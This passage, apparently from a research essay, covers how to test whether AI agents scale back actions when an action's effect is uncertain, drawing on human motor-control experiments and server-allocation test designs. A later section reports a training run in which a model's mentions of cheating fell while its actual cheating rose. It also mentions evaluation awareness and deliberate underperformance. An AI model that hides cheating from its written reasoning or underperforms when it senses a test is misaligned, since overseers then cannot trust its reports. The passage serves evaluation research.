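No laboratory experiment in economics appears to have held a multiplier's mean fixed and varied its spread. Engle–Warnick and Turdaliev (2005), in *An Experimental Test Of Taylor-Type Rules With Inexperienced Central Bankers*, came close to Brainard's setting by having people repeatedly set the interest rate for a computer economy with an inflation target. A large majority learned to control inflation, and simple rules linking the interest rate to economic conditions described their choices well. The experiment tested those rules rather than people's response to an uncertain multiplier, but researchers could adapt it by giving different groups economies in which the interest rate's effect has the same mean but a different spread.

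Studies of human movement provide closer evidence. Stronger muscle commands produce more random error, so people face a form of multiplicative uncertainty whenever they move. Models that assume people allow for this error explain many features of human movement. This suggests that people can attenuate in movements they have practised all their lives, but the models usually have to assume what loss people are minimizing.

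*Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty* (Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert, 2010) describes an experiment that closely resembles the control with uncertain traffic. Six people tried to guide a virtual ball to the centre of a line. The ball took one second to reach the line, and random forces pushed it sideways on the way. Participants could push back by moving a hand, but they lost points for the square of the final miss and the square of their pushes. The experimenters varied the strength of the random forces and the penalty for pushing.

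Someone minimizing the average number of points lost should respond the same way to a ball in a given position, however strong the random forces are. But when the forces were stronger, five of the six participants responded significantly more strongly if pushing lost them few points, and four did if it lost them many. Nagengast and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, meaning that participants disliked variable losses as well as high average ones. They also tested other explanations. For example, participants might have been trying to make the ball hit the line at a right angle, but their pushes made a right-angle hit less likely.

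An AI agent with the same kind of risk aversion would pass the traffic control if servers were free, because adding 5 servers minimizes both the average loss and its variance. But if adding servers cost 4a², the agent would add more than the usual 2.5 when traffic became less predictable. For example, if traffic could be 3 points higher or lower than expected, an agent that minimized the average loss plus one thirty-sixth of its variance would add 3.33 servers. Since 3.33 is also the right answer when persistence is uncertain, the tester should repeat the traffic control with costly servers before concluding that an agent understands persistence.

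People's attitudes to variance also differ. In *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, most participants were willing to accept a higher average effort when it varied than when it was fixed, while a minority demanded a lower average. An agent's response to risk in one task may therefore be a poor guide to its response in another.

Wrong beliefs can also go unnoticed when results are good. In an early experiment, people quickly touched a screen, trying to hit a green circle that earned points and avoid an overlapping red one that lost them. They came close to the best possible score, but *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* points out that such studies are not very sensitive tests of whether people know the distribution of their own errors. The website example has the same problem. An agent that believes the standard deviation is 0.8 when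 it is 1 adds 4.3 servers, and its expected loss is only 2.4% above the minimum.

### Announced and inferred uncertainty

A task that states the mean, the standard deviation and a squared loss is close to a textbook exercise, so the agent may just recall the formula. That is fine if the formula applies, and the controls for persistence and correlation test whether the agent recognizes when it doesn't. Changing the loss is another test. If overload is ten times as bad as spare capacity, the agent should add 6.8 servers when the multiplier could be either 1 or 3. None of these tests shows whether the agent would notice the uncertainty without being told.

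The tester can give the agent records from similar websites and let it work out how much the multiplier varies. Suppose the multiplier is always 2 in one set of records, but the load monitor has an error of 1 point. In the other set, the monitor is exact, but the multiplier is either 1 or 3. When operators added one server, the results vary by about 1 point in both sets. When they added four, the results still vary by about 1 point in the first set but by 4 in the second. Given a hundred records for each size of action, an agent that understands the difference should add almost exactly 5 servers to a website like those in the first set and 4 to one like those in the second. An agent that notices only that the results vary will add the same number to both.

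If an agent passes when the tester announces the spread but fails when it has to infer it, the likely problem is its estimate. If it fails both, the problem is probably how it uses the estimate, or what it is trying to minimize. Studies of people have found failures of both kinds. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* examined people who seemed to adjust poorly to random noise and to real changes in their surroundings. By disabling parts of an ideal learner one at a time, it traced the errors to people's estimates of the uncertainty and found that they responded sensibly to those estimates. But *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* found that, in a fast reaching task, people planned no better after seeing how variable their own movements were.

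### Written reasoning and awareness of the test

These comparisons are needed even when an agent explains its restraint, because it might write "I will add fewer servers because their effect is uncertain" and still add 4 servers in every version. Østensen and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer.

Training can widen this difference. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests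 that the pressure caused the drop in mentions.

Rewarding an agent for writing about uncertainty could cause the opposite problem. The agent might learn to discuss the multiplier's spread at length and still add 5 servers. Its explanation can suggest why an action was wrong, but the tester should judge calibration from the actions.

Those actions may change if the agent notices that it is in a test. Google's report includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* uses an automatic grader to judge how often a model knew it was being evaluated. A tester could compare the slope in runs with and without signs of awareness, but runs in which the model noticed the test without showing it would be misclassified. A more informative test presents the same numbers twice, once as an obvious exercise and once as a realistic job with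 ordinary logs and an operator's message. If the slope is 1 in the exercise and 0.3 in the job, the agent knows how to attenuate but usually doesn't.

### From numbers to tools

A realistic job also gives the agent options that the numerical question leaves out. For example, the agent may add a tenth of a server, read the load and then work out exactly how many more it needs. This is better than adding 4 at once, so a tester comparing its first action with 4 would wrongly mark it down. The tester can either score the whole sequence or have the supplier accept only one order an hour and base the score on the load during that hour. If the agent asks the operator how strong the servers are, the tester should record the question separately and calculate the best action from the operator's answer.

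To see whether the restraint depends on the setting, the tester can use the same numbers for other jobs, such as heating a room or offsetting a currency risk. An action that comes in only one size is a harder test, because the agent can't reuse the percentages. With a gap of 6 points, for example, the agent should move the website to the larger database if the effect is certain, but not if t = 2.
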